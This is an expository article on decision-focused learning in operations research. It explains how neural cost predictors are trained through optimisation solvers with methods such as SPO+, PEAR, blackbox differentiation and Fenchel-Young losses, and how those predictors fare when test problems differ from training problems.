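# Training cost predictors through an optimisation solver, and how well they generalise out of distribution

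## Predicted costs, solvers and the ways a test can differ from training

Delivery firms, power-grid operators and investment funds leave many decisions to optimisation software, which takes a list of costs and a set of constraints and returns the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraints. Often the costs are unknown when the decision is due. A routing program, for instance, needs the travel time on every road in a city over the next hour, which depends on traffic, weather and the day of the week. People usually predict the costs from available data with a statistical model, today often a neural network, and the optimisation software treats the predictions as true. Specialists in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that studies such planning problems, call this "predict-then-optimise".

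An engineer can train the model to match past costs, without involving the optimisation software. The alternative is decision-focused learning, which trains the model so that the software produces good plans from its predictions, even if some of those predictions are poor. Decision-focused learning often produces better plans when the test problems resemble the training problems, but conditions usually soon change as roads close, demand shifts or a firm expands into a larger city. How much of the advantage remains depends on what changed, so this section first names the parts of the system precisely.

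### The pipeline

Suppose a traveller has to cross a stretch of unsurveyed country from one corner to the other, with only an image of it to go by. This is the guiding example in *Learning with Combinatorial Optimization Layers* (Dalle, Baty and colleagues, 2022), and we use it here too.

The features, x, are whatever the system observes before it decides: in this case, the pixels of the image. A cost predictor f turns the features into a predicted cost for each cell of the map, ĉ = f(x). The solver receives ĉ and returns the best feasible decision for those costs. For paths, a common choice is Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast and exact method for finding the cheapest route through a network. A decision w is a list of zeros and ones, with a one for every cell on the path, so the predicted cost of a path is just the sum ĉ·w over the cells it crosses. Then the traveller sets off and pays the true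 costs c. The whole chain is

x → ĉ = f(x) → w(ĉ), the w in S with the smallest ĉ·w → c·w(ĉ),

where S is the feasible set, here all the connected paths from one corner to the other. True costs enter only at the last step, after the choice.

The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its cells. Liu (2026) explains in *Decision-Focused Learning* that the path with the lowest expected cost therefore depends only on each cell's average cost given the image. A predictor that got all those averages right would produce the best possible decisions, however it was trained. Real predictors make errors, though, and the training method influences where those errors fall.

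### Two-stage training, decision-focused learning and regret

Two-stage training separates prediction from optimisation. In the first stage, the engineer adjusts f to reduce a prediction loss over the training examples. This loss compares predicted with true costs without calling the solver, and the standard choice is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of ‖f(x) − c‖². In the second stage, the solver runs on the costs that f predicts. *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), calls this prediction-focused learning and notes that zero prediction error means a perfect decision. Real models make errors, though, and a model with a smaller prediction error can still lead to worse decisions.

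The standard measure of a decision's quality is regret, the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one:

regret = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c).

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the solver's path costs the same as the best path. Decision-focused learning trains f to make average regret small. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, introduced regret as a training target for this setting under the name "SPO loss". To compare problems with different cost levels, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, use normalised regret, which is the total regret over a test set divided by the sum of the best achievable costs in absolute value. A normalised regret of 5% means that the decisions cost 5% more than they had to.

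An example with two routes shows how far squared error and regret can diverge. Route A's true cost is 10 and route B's is 11, and two predictors forecast these costs differently.

| Predicted costs (A, B) | Squared error | Route chosen | True cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8, 10.6 | 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 | B | 11 | 1 |
| 5, 9 | 25 + 4 = 29 | A | 10 | 0 |

The first predictor is off by less than a unit on each route, but its errors reverse the order of the routes, so the traveller takes the wrong one and the normalised regret is 10%. The second is wrong by half on route A but gets the order right. Mandi and colleagues give a similar example with equal squared errors. Two items are worth 2.5 and 3, and there is room for one. The forecasts (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 2) each have a squared error of 1, but the first leads to the better item and the second to the worse.

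Regret depends only on how the predicted costs rank the feasible decisions, so it only loosely constrains the costs themselves. Multiplying every predicted cost by ten, for example, leaves regret unchanged. Elmachtoub and Grigas show the same looseness in a model fitted to data. They generated 20 observations of two edge costs that vary nonlinearly with a single feature, and fitted a straight line to each edge. The least-squares lines follow the points closely but cross in the wrong place, so the model picks the wrong edge for a range of feature values. The lines fitted by minimising regret are far from the points but lead to no wrong choices on the training data. Many other pairs of lines would do equally well, as long as they cross where the feature lies between 0.8 and 0.9.

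Decision-focused learning is attractive because a simple model cannot be accurate everywhere, and training on regret puts its limited accuracy where it affects a choice. The 2024 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research* gives the example of routing, where an imprecise travel time does no harm on a road that the best route could never include. But this is true of the training problems and may not hold under new conditions. If a bridge closes, the best route may use roads whose costs the model did not need to predict accurately in training.

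The term "surrogate loss" can be confusing in this literature. Regret is hard to train on because a small change in predicted costs usually leaves the path unchanged, so most methods replace it with a smoother loss, such as SPO+ or a Fenchel-Young loss (the next section explains both). Papers call these replacements surrogate losses, but mean squared error is also a surrogate, since people running a delivery fleet don't care about squared errors as such. Separating surrogates from the real objective therefore groups SPO+ with mean squared error. It is more useful to distinguish losses that call the solver from losses that do not. *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (Schiffer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms decision-focused and decision-agnostic training. A few methods are borderline, such as LAVA, which Lee and colleagues include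 in their comparisons. LAVA computes neighbouring solutions once, in advance, and so avoids solving again during training. Its loss still depends on the feasible set, so for questions about generalisation it belongs with the solver-based group.

### Recorded costs and recorded decisions

The available training methods depend on which data were recorded. In the convenient case, the data pair features with true costs, such as images with the measured cost of each cell, or road conditions with the travel times that followed. The solver can then use the true costs to find the best decision in hindsight. This makes it possible to compute regret for any prediction, and to use either two-stage or decision-focused training.

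Other records contain good decisions but no costs. For example, vehicle trajectories show which routes drivers took, but not what they thought each road would cost them. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) addresses that situation. In other cases, a slow exact algorithm has already solved a batch of problems, and an engineer wants a fast system that copies its answers. Two-stage training can't be used here because there are no recorded costs to fit, so training instead compares the solver's decision with the recorded one. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019) did this for the map problem in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, using a loss that counts the cells on which the predicted and true shortest paths differ.

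Dalle and colleagues call the first situation learning by experience and the second learning by imitation. Schiffer and colleagues add a less informative version of the first, in which the data include only the cost of the decision taken. For example, a driver learns how long the chosen road took but not how long the others would have taken.

Imitation is the usual setting for structured learning, which trains a model and a solver together to output a whole combinatorial object such as a path, a schedule or a labelled image. The approach dates from the early 2000s, when researchers wanted computers to divide images into regions. Nobody could say what cost to assign to a wrong pixel, but there were plenty of correctly divided images to copy. In the operations-research form, combinatorial optimisation augmented machine learning, the solver may handle an easier problem than the real one, in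 which case the numbers the network gives it are not forecasts of anything. Schiffer and colleagues compare them to knobs that the network turns to push the solver towards low-cost solutions. *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (2021), which builds a shortest-path solver into a policy, likewise notes in a footnote that the exact costs do not have to be learned when only the best trajectories matter.

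That freedom makes the predictions harder to reuse. A model that learned from routes alone outputs numbers without a unit, which are meaningful only with the solver used in training, whereas a model fitted to measured travel times outputs minutes, which any other program can use.

### What can change between training and test

Work on decision-focused learning has mostly assumed that test data come from the same distribution as training data. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) makes the same observation about work on decision-aligned losses. "Generalisation" in these papers can therefore be a modest claim or a demanding one, and it helps to distinguish five cases.

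**New inputs from the same source.** The ordinary test in machine learning uses new examples from the same process as the training examples. For one such test, Vlastelica and colleagues generated 10,000 training images of random terrain in the style of the video game Warcraft II, on square grids of 12, 18, 24 or 30 cells a side. Each type of terrain had a fixed cost that the network was not given. On 12-by-12 grids, the network with Dijkstra's algorithm inside it found a cheapest path for 99.7% of the training maps and 96.0% of new ones. At 30 by 30 the figures were 97.4% and 94.0%. An ordinary image network that output the path directly, without a solver, reached 100% on the small training maps but 23% on new ones, and at 30 by 30 it got none of the new maps right. So a solver inside the network helps a great deal on new maps. However, the experiment does not compare solver-based with two-stage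 training, and the new maps come from the same generator and have the same size as the training maps.

The other four cases are out of distribution, meaning that the test problems come from a different process.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of the features changes while the relation between features and costs stays the same. Suppose the training maps show mostly grass and forest, and the test maps are half water. Water has the same cost as before, but the predictor has seen few examples of it. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026), which studies the allocation of computing power in data centres, lists changes in user demand, task types and market dynamics as reasons why test workloads stop resembling the training data. It attributes the weakness of decision-focused learning to optimising decisions for the training distribution only. Ordinary training on mean squared error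 also has this limitation, so the argument does not by itself show which method suffers more.

**The relation between features and costs can change**, so that the same image goes with different costs. After a week of rain, cells of bare earth turn to mud and cost twice as much, but the stored image does not change. No predictor can learn this from the old data, whatever loss it is trained with. Its errors matter only if they reverse a choice. In the two-route case, if every true cost doubles, A is still the better route. If only A's cost rises, from 10 to 12, B becomes the better route, so the predictor in the table that had a regret of 1 is now correct, by luck, and the other is wrong.

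In a **constraint shift**, the set of feasible decisions changes, though the predicted costs may still be as good as before. Elmachtoub and Grigas assume in their basic set-up that the feasible set is fixed and known. Lee and colleagues note that most evaluations hold it fixed between training and test, but that constraints change after deployment because resources run short, a policy is updated or somebody tightens a risk limit. One of their tests swaps the origin and destination of a shortest-path problem across the grid, so that the same edge costs apply to a different journey.

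Suppose the authorities open a toll road, route C, with a published cost of 8. The predictor that forecast (10.8, 10.6) for routes A and B now leads to C, and its regret falls to 0. The predictor that forecast (5, 9) still leads to A, so the traveller incurs a cost of 10 where 8 was possible, a regret of 2. Its forecast of 5 for A was harmless when B was the only alternative. If the authorities closed route B instead, both predictors would lead to A with zero regret. A predictor trained only on recorded routes would have a further problem with the toll road, because its forecasts have no units and cannot be compared with a cost of 8 in real units.

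**Larger instances** have the same character as the training problems but more cells, customers or vehicles. Some predictors cannot run on them. The linear model in Elmachtoub and Grigas's network example has a separate row of coefficients for every edge, so it cannot predict a cost for an edge that was not in the training network. A neural network that reads an image patch by patch can output one cost per cell for a map of any size, and the formulation of Dalle and colleagues allows the graph and its dimension to vary from one input to the next. Even when a predictor runs on a larger instance, the decisions may be worse. A 30-by-30 grid has 900 cells against 144 for a 12-by-12 grid, so it has many more possible paths. Some of them are nearly as good as the best one, which gives small prediction errors more chances to change the outcome.

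In practice, several of these changes tend to happen together. A delivery firm that moves into a bigger city gets new features, new driving conditions, new delivery rules and longer routes all at once, so one bad result there would not be enough to tell which change caused it.

The size of a shift is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Liu gives an example with one route of fixed cost 1 and another whose cost depends on a feature. Adding 5 to the second route's cost wherever the feature is below 1 is a large shift by the usual statistical distances, but the best decision stays the same everywhere because the fixed route was already better in that region. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, give an example with police districts. If demand for police grows evenly across a city, the old boundary between two districts remains optimal, but if the same demand moves to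 a different part of the city, the boundary is wrong. They therefore propose monitoring a deployed plan by estimating its regret under current conditions, and ignoring shifts that leave the plan adequate. Tests of cost predictors under shift should likewise report regret, preferably with that of a two-stage predictor for comparison.

Inputs can also change without any outside event when a system makes repeated decisions and each one affects what comes next. If a dispatching system sends most of its vans to the north of a city in the morning, it will have few in the south that afternoon. The cost predictor's inputs then depend partly on its own earlier outputs. If the training data came from a different dispatcher, such as an expert who always kept the vans well spread out, the system can drift into situations missing from that data, even though the customers, roads and traffic behave exactly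 as they did in training.

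## How a network is trained through a solver

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training software calculates how much the loss would change if each weight (an adjustable number in the network) rose slightly. These slopes form the gradient, and the software moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds the slopes by backpropagation, which works backwards through the calculation and multiplies the slopes of its stages. Decision-focused learning has three stages: the weights determine the predicted costs ĉ, the solver turns ĉ into a decision w(ĉ), and the regret of that decision is the loss. The slope of the solver stage is zero almost everywhere, so the product is also zero and the weights don't move.

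### Why regret has no useful gradient

In the two-route example, the true costs are 10 for A and 11 for B. If the forecasts are 10.8 for A and 10.6 for B, the traveller takes B and the regret is 1. If a training step lowers the forecast for A to 10.7, B still looks cheaper and the regret is still 1. Once A's forecast drops below 10.6, the regret falls to 0 in one jump. A plot of regret over all pairs of forecasts would show two flat areas with a sudden drop between them, along the line where the forecasts are equal.

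Any solver that picks from a finite list of decisions produces a landscape like this, usually with many more regions. Each decision is the best one for a whole region of predicted costs, so changing the predictions within a region doesn't change the decision. Vlastelica and colleagues point out that the gradient exists at nearly every point but is zero there.

Allowing fractional decisions, such as sending 40% of the vans down one road, does not help by itself. As Dalle and colleagues explain, a linear objective almost always has its optimum at a corner of the feasible set, so as the predicted costs change, the solution stays at one corner until it jumps to another. Raising each predicted cost a little and rerunning the solver would take 900 runs for a single training image on a 30-by-30 map, and most of them would return the same path.

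Schiffer and colleagues cite work in which searching for good weights without any gradient found excellent policies, but only for linear-type models of moderate size. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that minimising regret includes, as a special case, the problem of sorting items into two classes with the fewest mistakes. That problem can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

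Researchers have therefore looked for a substitute for the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted costs. Ordinary backpropagation then carries this substitute into the network.

### SPO+: a hinge loss for decisions

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with a loss called SPO+:

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c·w − 2ĉ·w) + 2ĉ·w(c) − c·w(c).

The notation is the same as for regret, and some regrouping makes the formula easier to read:

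SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of [(c·w − c·w(c)) − 2(ĉ·w − ĉ·w(c))].

The term c·w − c·w(c) is the true extra cost of choosing w instead of the best decision, and ĉ·w − ĉ·w(c) is the predicted extra cost. So the loss is the largest amount by which any decision's true extra cost exceeds twice its predicted extra cost.

Route B truly costs 1 more than route A, but the forecasts (10.8 for A, 10.6 for B) make it 0.2 cheaper. The loss is therefore 1 − 2 × (−0.2) = 1.4. This is more than the regret of 1, and SPO+ is never below regret. The solver's choice w(ĉ) is at least as cheap as w(c) under the predictions, so its predicted extra cost is zero or negative. The formula subtracts twice that amount from the true extra cost, which is the regret, so the result is at least the regret. If training makes SPO+ small, regret on the training data must therefore be small too.

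Unlike regret, SPO+ slopes downhill towards better predictions. It is convex in ĉ, meaning bowl-shaped, with no false valleys for gradient descent to get stuck in. It does have kinks, where it has no single slope, but any slope between those on either side of a kink will do for training. Mathematicians call such a slope a subgradient. For SPO+ it is

2(w(c) − w(2ĉ − c)),

so it takes one solver call, on the mixed costs 2ĉ − c. The best decision w(c) does not depend on the network, and the engineer can compute it once before training. In the example the mixed costs are (21.6 − 10, 21.2 − 11) = (11.6, 10.2). The solver picks B, and the subgradient is 2 × ((1, 0) − (0, 1)) = (2, −2). Gradient descent moves the opposite way, so it lowers the forecast for A and raises the one for B.

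Suppose training adjusts the forecasts directly, with a step size of 0.1. After one step they are (10.6, 10.8). The traveller now takes the correct road and the regret is 0, but the SPO+ loss is still 0.6. A second step gives (10.4, 11.0), and the loss reaches zero. In this example, the loss is zero whenever the forecast for B exceeds the forecast for A by at least 0.5, half of the true gap. The other predictor from the earlier example, with forecasts (5, 9), therefore has an SPO+ loss of zero, and training would not change it even though its forecast for A is half the true cost.

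This safety margin comes from the support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s. Its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − cĉ) for a label c of +1 or −1 and a prediction ĉ, is zero only when an item lies on the correct side of the dividing line by at least a set distance. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ reduces to this formula in the two-class case. Researchers in structured learning had already extended the idea to whole objects such as labelled images. Their structured hinge loss requires the correct object to outscore every alternative by a margin that grows with the number of errors in the alternative. Schiffer and colleagues trace SPO+ to this loss. SPO+ replaces the error count with the true extra cost of a decision, so a wrong route with a higher extra cost needs a wider margin.

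The factor 2 is partly a matter of convenience. Elmachtoub and Grigas start with a general multiplier α and show that, before their last approximation, a large enough α gives the regret exactly. Setting α to 2 and replacing the predicted optimal cost ĉ·w(ĉ) with ĉ·w(c) makes the loss convex. They also prove that minimising SPO+ is equivalent to minimising regret under certain conditions, which the next section covers.

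SPO+ needs training data that includes the true cost of every option, even the roads that nobody took. It also needs a solver that accepts the mixed costs, which can be negative. For example, if the forecast for A were 4, its mixed cost would be 8 − 10 = −2. Dijkstra's algorithm can fail on negative costs, so training may require a different path algorithm.

### Smoothing the problem and differentiating its optimality conditions

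A different approach changes the optimisation problem so that its solution moves gradually. Add a small quadratic penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to the objective and allow fractional decisions. If the traveller sends a share p of the traffic down A and 1 − p down B, the penalty makes an even split attractive, and the best share is

p = 1/2 + (ĉ_B − ĉ_A)/(2μ),

cut off at 0 and 1. With μ = 1 and forecasts (10.8, 10.6), p is 0.4. When the forecast for A falls by 0.1, p rises by 0.05, so the decision now responds to small changes.

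Larger problems have no such simple formula for the solution, but there are equations that the solution must satisfy. At an optimum, the slope of the objective exactly balances the pressure of the binding constraints, the ones that the solution presses against. Written out,

∇φ(w) + ĉ + Jᵀy = 0 and Jw = b,

where φ is the part of the objective that does not depend on the predictions (here the penalty), each row of J is a binding constraint, and y holds the pressures. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Differentiating them gives a system of linear equations for how w moves when ĉ moves, and standard linear algebra solves it. Lee and colleagues credit the technique for quadratic problems to Amos and Kolter's OptNet (2017), and the use of a quadratic penalty in this setting to Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2019).

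Lee and colleagues took the algebra one step further in 2026 and found a short formula for the result. Let H be the curvature of φ, and define

P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹.

The linear equations say that a small change dĉ in the predictions moves the decision by −P dĉ. By the chain rule, the gradient of regret is then −P(∇φ(w) + c). The balance condition allows us to replace ∇φ(w) + c by −(ĉ − c) − Jᵀy, and P multiplied by Jᵀ is zero, because a decision cannot move against its binding constraints. What remains is

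gradient of regret = P(ĉ − c).

ĉ − c is just the prediction error, and it is also the gradient of half the squared error, the signal that two-stage training uses. P removes from this error everything that cannot move the decision, and rescales the rest. Lee and colleagues call the method PEAR, for "projected error as regret-gradient".

In the two-route case the error is (0.8, −0.4). The binding constraint requires the two shares to add up to one, so traffic can only move from one route to the other. The error splits into a common part, (0.2, 0.2), and a difference, (0.6, −0.6). The common part makes both routes look more expensive by the same amount, which has no effect on the choice. P therefore removes it, and the gradient is (0.6, −0.6).

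In larger networks, many prediction errors cancel in this way. Lee and colleagues use a 5-by-5 grid of crossings joined by 40 one-way roads that lead right or down. If the predictor overestimates all roads into a crossing by 1 and underestimates all roads out of it by 1, no path's total changes. Counting the flow constraints shows that 24 of the 40 independent directions of error leave the ranking of paths unchanged, so only the other 16 can affect which path is chosen.

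Training on regret alone therefore corrects the other 24 directions only as a side effect of how the network shares its weights. In the two-route example, the projected gradient moves the forecasts from (10.8, 10.6) towards (10.2, 11.2), where the difference between them is correct but both are still 0.2 too high. Two-stage training with a flexible enough model would continue to (10, 11). If a new road then opened with a posted cost of 10.1, a traveller using the regret-trained predictor would take it and incur a regret of 0.1, while one using the two-stage predictor would stay on A.

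The theorem needs three conditions. The objective must curve upwards in every direction, the binding constraints must be independent of each other, and relaxing any binding constraint must improve the optimum, so that small changes in ĉ do not alter which constraints bind. Portfolio choice meets the first condition naturally because its risk term supplies the curvature, and the formula gives the gradient of the investor's actual objective. For shortest paths the curvature comes only from the added penalty, so the formula gives the gradient of the smoothed problem's regret, which includes the penalty. If we count only travel costs in the example, the gradient is (0.5, −0.5) instead of (0.6, −0.6).

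Smoothing also leaves some flat areas. With μ = 1 and forecasts of (12, 9), the formula for p gives −1, which is cut off at 0. All the traffic goes down B, and a slight change in the forecasts does not alter that, so the gradient is zero although the regret is 1. A μ above 3 would make the gradient nonzero, but it would also spread traffic over both routes when the forecasts are nearly right. Lee and colleagues use normal injection, which adds back a little of the part of the error that P removed. In their experiments, the added part is 0.1 times as long as the projected error. Because its length is proportional to that of the projected error, it can redirect a weak gradient but adds nothing where the gradient is exactly zero.

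For each training example, an update runs the smoothed solver once and solves one set of linear equations. PEAR's equations involve only the binding constraints, and it needs no second optimisation. Its training data must include the true costs, whereas general differentiable layers such as OptNet can also train on recorded decisions, because they supply the derivative of the decision with respect to the predicted costs and leave the choice of loss open. For problems with whole-number decisions, such as choosing which items to pack in a bag, training has to use a version that allows fractions. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (Spitzer and Sanson, 2026) describes this as a substantial approximation.

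### Blackbox differentiation: two solver calls and a ramp

Vlastelica and colleagues use the exact solver as a black box, without smoothing it or allowing fractional decisions. Their three-step method works with any loss L that depends on the decision.

1. Run the solver on ĉ to get the decision w(ĉ), and compute the slope of L with respect to that decision, dL/dw.
2. Run the solver again on the shifted costs ĉ + λ·dL/dw, where λ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Call the result w_λ.
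3. Use (w_λ − w(ĉ))/λ as the gradient with respect to ĉ.

The shift raises the cost of the harmful parts of the current decision, so w_λ has a lower loss while its predicted cost is still fairly low. The gradient step lowers the predicted cost of whatever only w_λ uses and raises the predicted cost of whatever only w(ĉ) uses.

If L is regret, dL/dw is the true cost vector (10, 11). With λ = 1, the shifted costs are (20.8, 21.6), so the solver switches from B to A and the gradient is (1, −1). With λ = 0.1, the shifted costs are (11.8, 11.7), so the solver stays on B and the gradient is zero. The gradient is nonzero only when the shift is large enough to change the decision, which here requires λ above 0.2.

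Vlastelica and colleagues prove that this gradient is the exact slope of a function that interpolates between the flat areas. In the example, the true cost of the chosen route jumps from 10 to 11 as soon as the forecast for A rises above the forecast for B. The interpolation replaces the jump with a ramp, which begins at 10 where the forecasts are equal and reaches 11 where A's forecast is λ higher. A larger λ makes the ramp longer, so it covers predictions farther from the boundary, but the interpolation then approximates the true cost less closely. Earlier researchers had used the same update rule in other contexts and recommended letting λ shrink to zero, which gives the correct gradient of zero. Vlastelica and colleagues used λ values of about 10 to 20.

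The method calls the solver twice per training example and does not need true costs. The cell-counting loss for the Warcraft maps has a slope of −1 for every cell on the recorded path and +1 for every other cell, so the second call uses lower costs for the cells on the recorded path. Vlastelica and colleagues also trained networks through Gurobi, a commercial solver, for travelling-salesman tours, and through a specialised algorithm that pairs up points at the lowest total cost. All the models trained in under two hours on one graphics processor, and the solver took most of the time only on the large travelling-salesman problems.

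### Random noise and the Fenchel-Young loss

Another way to keep the exact solver is to run it many times on slightly different costs and average the answers. Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, define the perturbed decision as

w_ε(ĉ) = the average of w(ĉ + εZ) over random noise Z,

where ε sets the strength of the noise. For the forecasts (10.8, 10.6), normally distributed noise with ε = 1 makes A look cheaper in 44% of draws, so the average decision is (0.44, 0.56). With ε = 0.1, the share of A falls to 8%. The share changes smoothly with the forecasts, and it is never exactly 0 or 1, so there is always a slope. Very weak noise gives back the solver's exact decision, and very strong noise gives an average that hardly depends on the forecasts.

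The idea of adding noise goes back to models of human choice, in which people pick the best option given an uncertain impression of what each one is worth. When someone picks one item from a list and the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the probability of picking each item is given by the softmax function, which classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. Berthet and colleagues also prove that the average decision is the exact solution of a smoothed problem with a penalty determined by the noise. Adding noise is therefore closely related to adding a quadratic penalty, but it uses the original solver and doesn't require writing the penalty down.

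In practice, the computer draws M samples of noise, runs the solver once with each sample added to the predicted costs, and averages the M decisions. The solver runs are independent, so they can run in parallel. They also give the slope of the average decision with respect to the predicted costs. For normally distributed noise, this slope is the average of w(ĉ + εZ)Zᵀ/ε, a matrix that shows how each part of the decision varies with the noise on each cost. The slope can be used with any loss on the decision, including regret, which requires the true costs.

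For training on recorded decisions there is a simpler option. Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, gave a general recipe for building a convex loss from a smoothed prediction rule. With noise as the smoother, the loss for a recorded target decision w̄ is

The loss is L(ĉ, w̄) = ĉ·w̄ − E_Z[min_{w ∈ S} (ĉ + εZ)·w] + a constant, where E_Z is the average over Z.

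The loss measures how much more the target costs under the predictions than the best decision costs, on average, under noisy versions of them. Its gradient with respect to the predicted costs is the target minus the average decision under noise. Papers that maximise scores, with θ = −ĉ, reverse the sign and write the average minus the target. In the example, with A as the target and ε = 1, the gradient is (1, 0) − (0.44, 0.56) = (0.56, −0.56). Training lowers the predicted cost of A until nearly all the noisy runs return it.

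Computing this gradient requires only the M decisions, so there is no table of slopes to estimate. Each update takes M solver calls per example. Using fewer draws makes individual updates noisier, but the estimate is correct on average for any M.

The Fenchel-Young loss does not include the true cost of a mistake. Suppose A costs 10. If B costs 10.01, choosing it hardly matters, but if B costs 20, choosing it doubles the traveller's cost. The Fenchel-Young gradient is the same in both cases because the target is A in both. The SPO+ gradient also points the same way in both cases, but it becomes zero once the predicted gap reaches half the true gap, which is 0.005 in the first case and 5 in the second. A model too limited to avoid every mistake can use this information to choose between them. Training only on the best decisions in hindsight therefore discards useful information when true costs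 are available.

### Learned numbers as settings for the solver

A network that learns only from recorded decisions need not output real costs. In Berthet and colleagues' formulas, the average decision depends only on ĉ/ε, so doubling both the predicted costs and the noise leaves every average, and every gradient with respect to the scaled costs, unchanged. Recorded decisions therefore provide no basis for choosing between a forecast of 10 minutes and one of 20 if the noise doubles too. Adding the same constant to the forecasts for A and B also changes nothing. The decisions determine which routes must have lower predicted costs than others and, relative to the noise, by how much.

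Training a network through a solver is useful when the true costs are not in a form the solver can use. Schiffer and colleagues describe an airline that assigns aircraft to sequences of flights. If each pair of consecutive flights had a fixed cost, a fast standard algorithm could find the cheapest assignment. But delays spread from one flight to the next, so the real cost of a pair depends on the rest of the sequence, and no algorithm can solve this problem at the size airlines need. The network therefore assigns an artificial cost to each pair, and the fast algorithm uses these costs to choose the assignment. A high artificial cost on a tight connection makes the algorithm avoid it. The airline can keep its existing software, including its rules on maintenance and crews.

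Such settings need good plans to imitate. The best plans in hindsight, computed once all the delays of a past day are known, rely on information that the planner will not have. If a particular flight happened to be late one day, the best plan for that day avoided it, so plans from different days give the network contradictory examples. Schiffer and colleagues describe a method by Bouvier and colleagues (2025) that alternates between two steps. First, for each past day, the solver looks for a plan that has a low cost under both that day's delays and the network's current settings, with a constant κ to balance the two. Then the network trains with a Fenchel-Young loss to reproduce those plans. Taking the current settings into account makes the plans for different days agree with each other, so over several rounds the network learns one policy that does reasonably well across all the days.

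Unlike an accurate forecast, artificial settings can compensate for a solver that leaves out part of the real problem. But the compensation is tuned to the flight schedules in the training set and may not work for other schedules.

### Fewer and less exact solver calls

The remedies need quite different amounts of solver work. The table shows what each one does for one training example in one update.

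| Method | Solver calls | Data | Chosen by the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training with MSE | none | true costs | – |
| SPO+ | 1, plus 1 before training starts | true costs | usually nothing |
| PEAR | 1 smoothed solve and a linear system | true costs | penalty strength μ, for linear problems |
| Blackbox differentiation | 2 | true costs or decisions | step λ |
| Perturbed decision with any loss | M | true costs or decisions | noise ε, number of draws M |
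| Fenchel-Young loss with noise | M | decisions | noise ε, number of draws M |

With 10,000 training maps and 30 passes through the data, SPO+ takes about 300,000 solver calls, and a Fenchel-Young loss with ten draws takes 3 million. That is manageable for shortest paths on small grids. But if each call solves a hard scheduling problem and takes a minute, the SPO+ calls alone would take about seven months on one processor.

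Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, run the solver only occasionally during training. Each run produces a decision and a shadow price for each scarce resource. Suppose a hiker is filling a bag of limited capacity, and the solver finds a shadow price of 2 per kilogram. An item with a predicted value of 9 and a weight of 4 kilograms has a net value of 9 − 2 × 4 = 1, so it goes in. An item with a negative net value stays out. With the shadow prices fixed, a softmax turns this comparison into a smooth share between 0 and 1 for each item. The loss is minus the total true value of the items, with each item weighted by its share.

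Gradient descent can then run for many passes before the prices go out of date and the solver has to refresh them. Refreshing every tenth pass cuts solver calls by a factor of ten. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues prove that regret vanishes as training minimises the loss and the softmax sharpens, provided that the prices are optimal for the current predictions and the fractional version of the problem always has a whole-number solution. Shortest paths and simple assignment problems typically meet the second condition, but knapsack problems do not, and for them the bound has an extra error term. The method applies only to problems that split into groups with one choice from each, which include most of the standard benchmark tasks.

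LAVA avoids running the solver during training by computing neighbouring solutions in advance. In a linear problem, a corner of the feasible set is optimal if no adjacent corner has a lower cost. So for each training example, it is enough to compare the predicted cost of the best decision with the predicted costs of its neighbours, and the neighbours stay the same as the network learns. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues list other ways to reduce computation, such as reusing stored solutions or using sampled decisions to fit a separate loss for each training example that is quick to compute.

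Methods that skip the solver still depend on its constraints. The price of 2 per kilogram holds only for the bag used in training. In a smaller bag, capacity is scarcer and the price goes up, so items that were safely included now lie near the cut-off, where small errors in their predicted values can change which items are chosen. These losses save computing time, but there is no reason to expect them to cope better with new constraints merely because they call the solver less often.

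Another way to save time is to use a solver that does not find the exact optimum. The SPO+ loss contains a maximum over all decisions, so a heuristic that misses the maximum makes the loss too small, and it may no longer be an upper bound on the regret. Fenchel-Young losses offer a cleaner solution. We can give every decision a probability that falls exponentially with its predicted cost, instead of adding noise to the costs, and the gradient is again the target decision minus the average decision. Computing that average exactly is usually infeasible because there are too many decisions.

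Schiffer and colleagues point to work by Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues (2025) that estimates the average plan by local search. A local search starts from a feasible plan and makes small changes, such as swapping two stops on a delivery tour. The sampling version always accepts a swap that lowers the predicted cost, and accepts one that raises it with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows. At a temperature of 1, a swap that adds 0.2 is accepted 82% of the time. With suitably chosen proposals, the plans visited over a long run occur with the right probabilities, so their average approximates the exact one. A firm that already has a good local search for its routing problem can therefore train a network through it, even if no exact solver could handle the problem.

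### The scale of the predicted costs

Most of these methods shift the predicted costs and look at how the decision changes. SPO+ subtracts the true costs, blackbox differentiation adds λ·dL/dw, and perturbed optimisers add noise scaled by ε. Multiplying all the predicted costs by 100 leaves the solver's choice the same, but makes the shift needed to change that choice 100 times larger. Spitzer and Sanson show how this can derail training, because λ and ε stay fixed while the network's outputs grow or shrink from one pass to the next.

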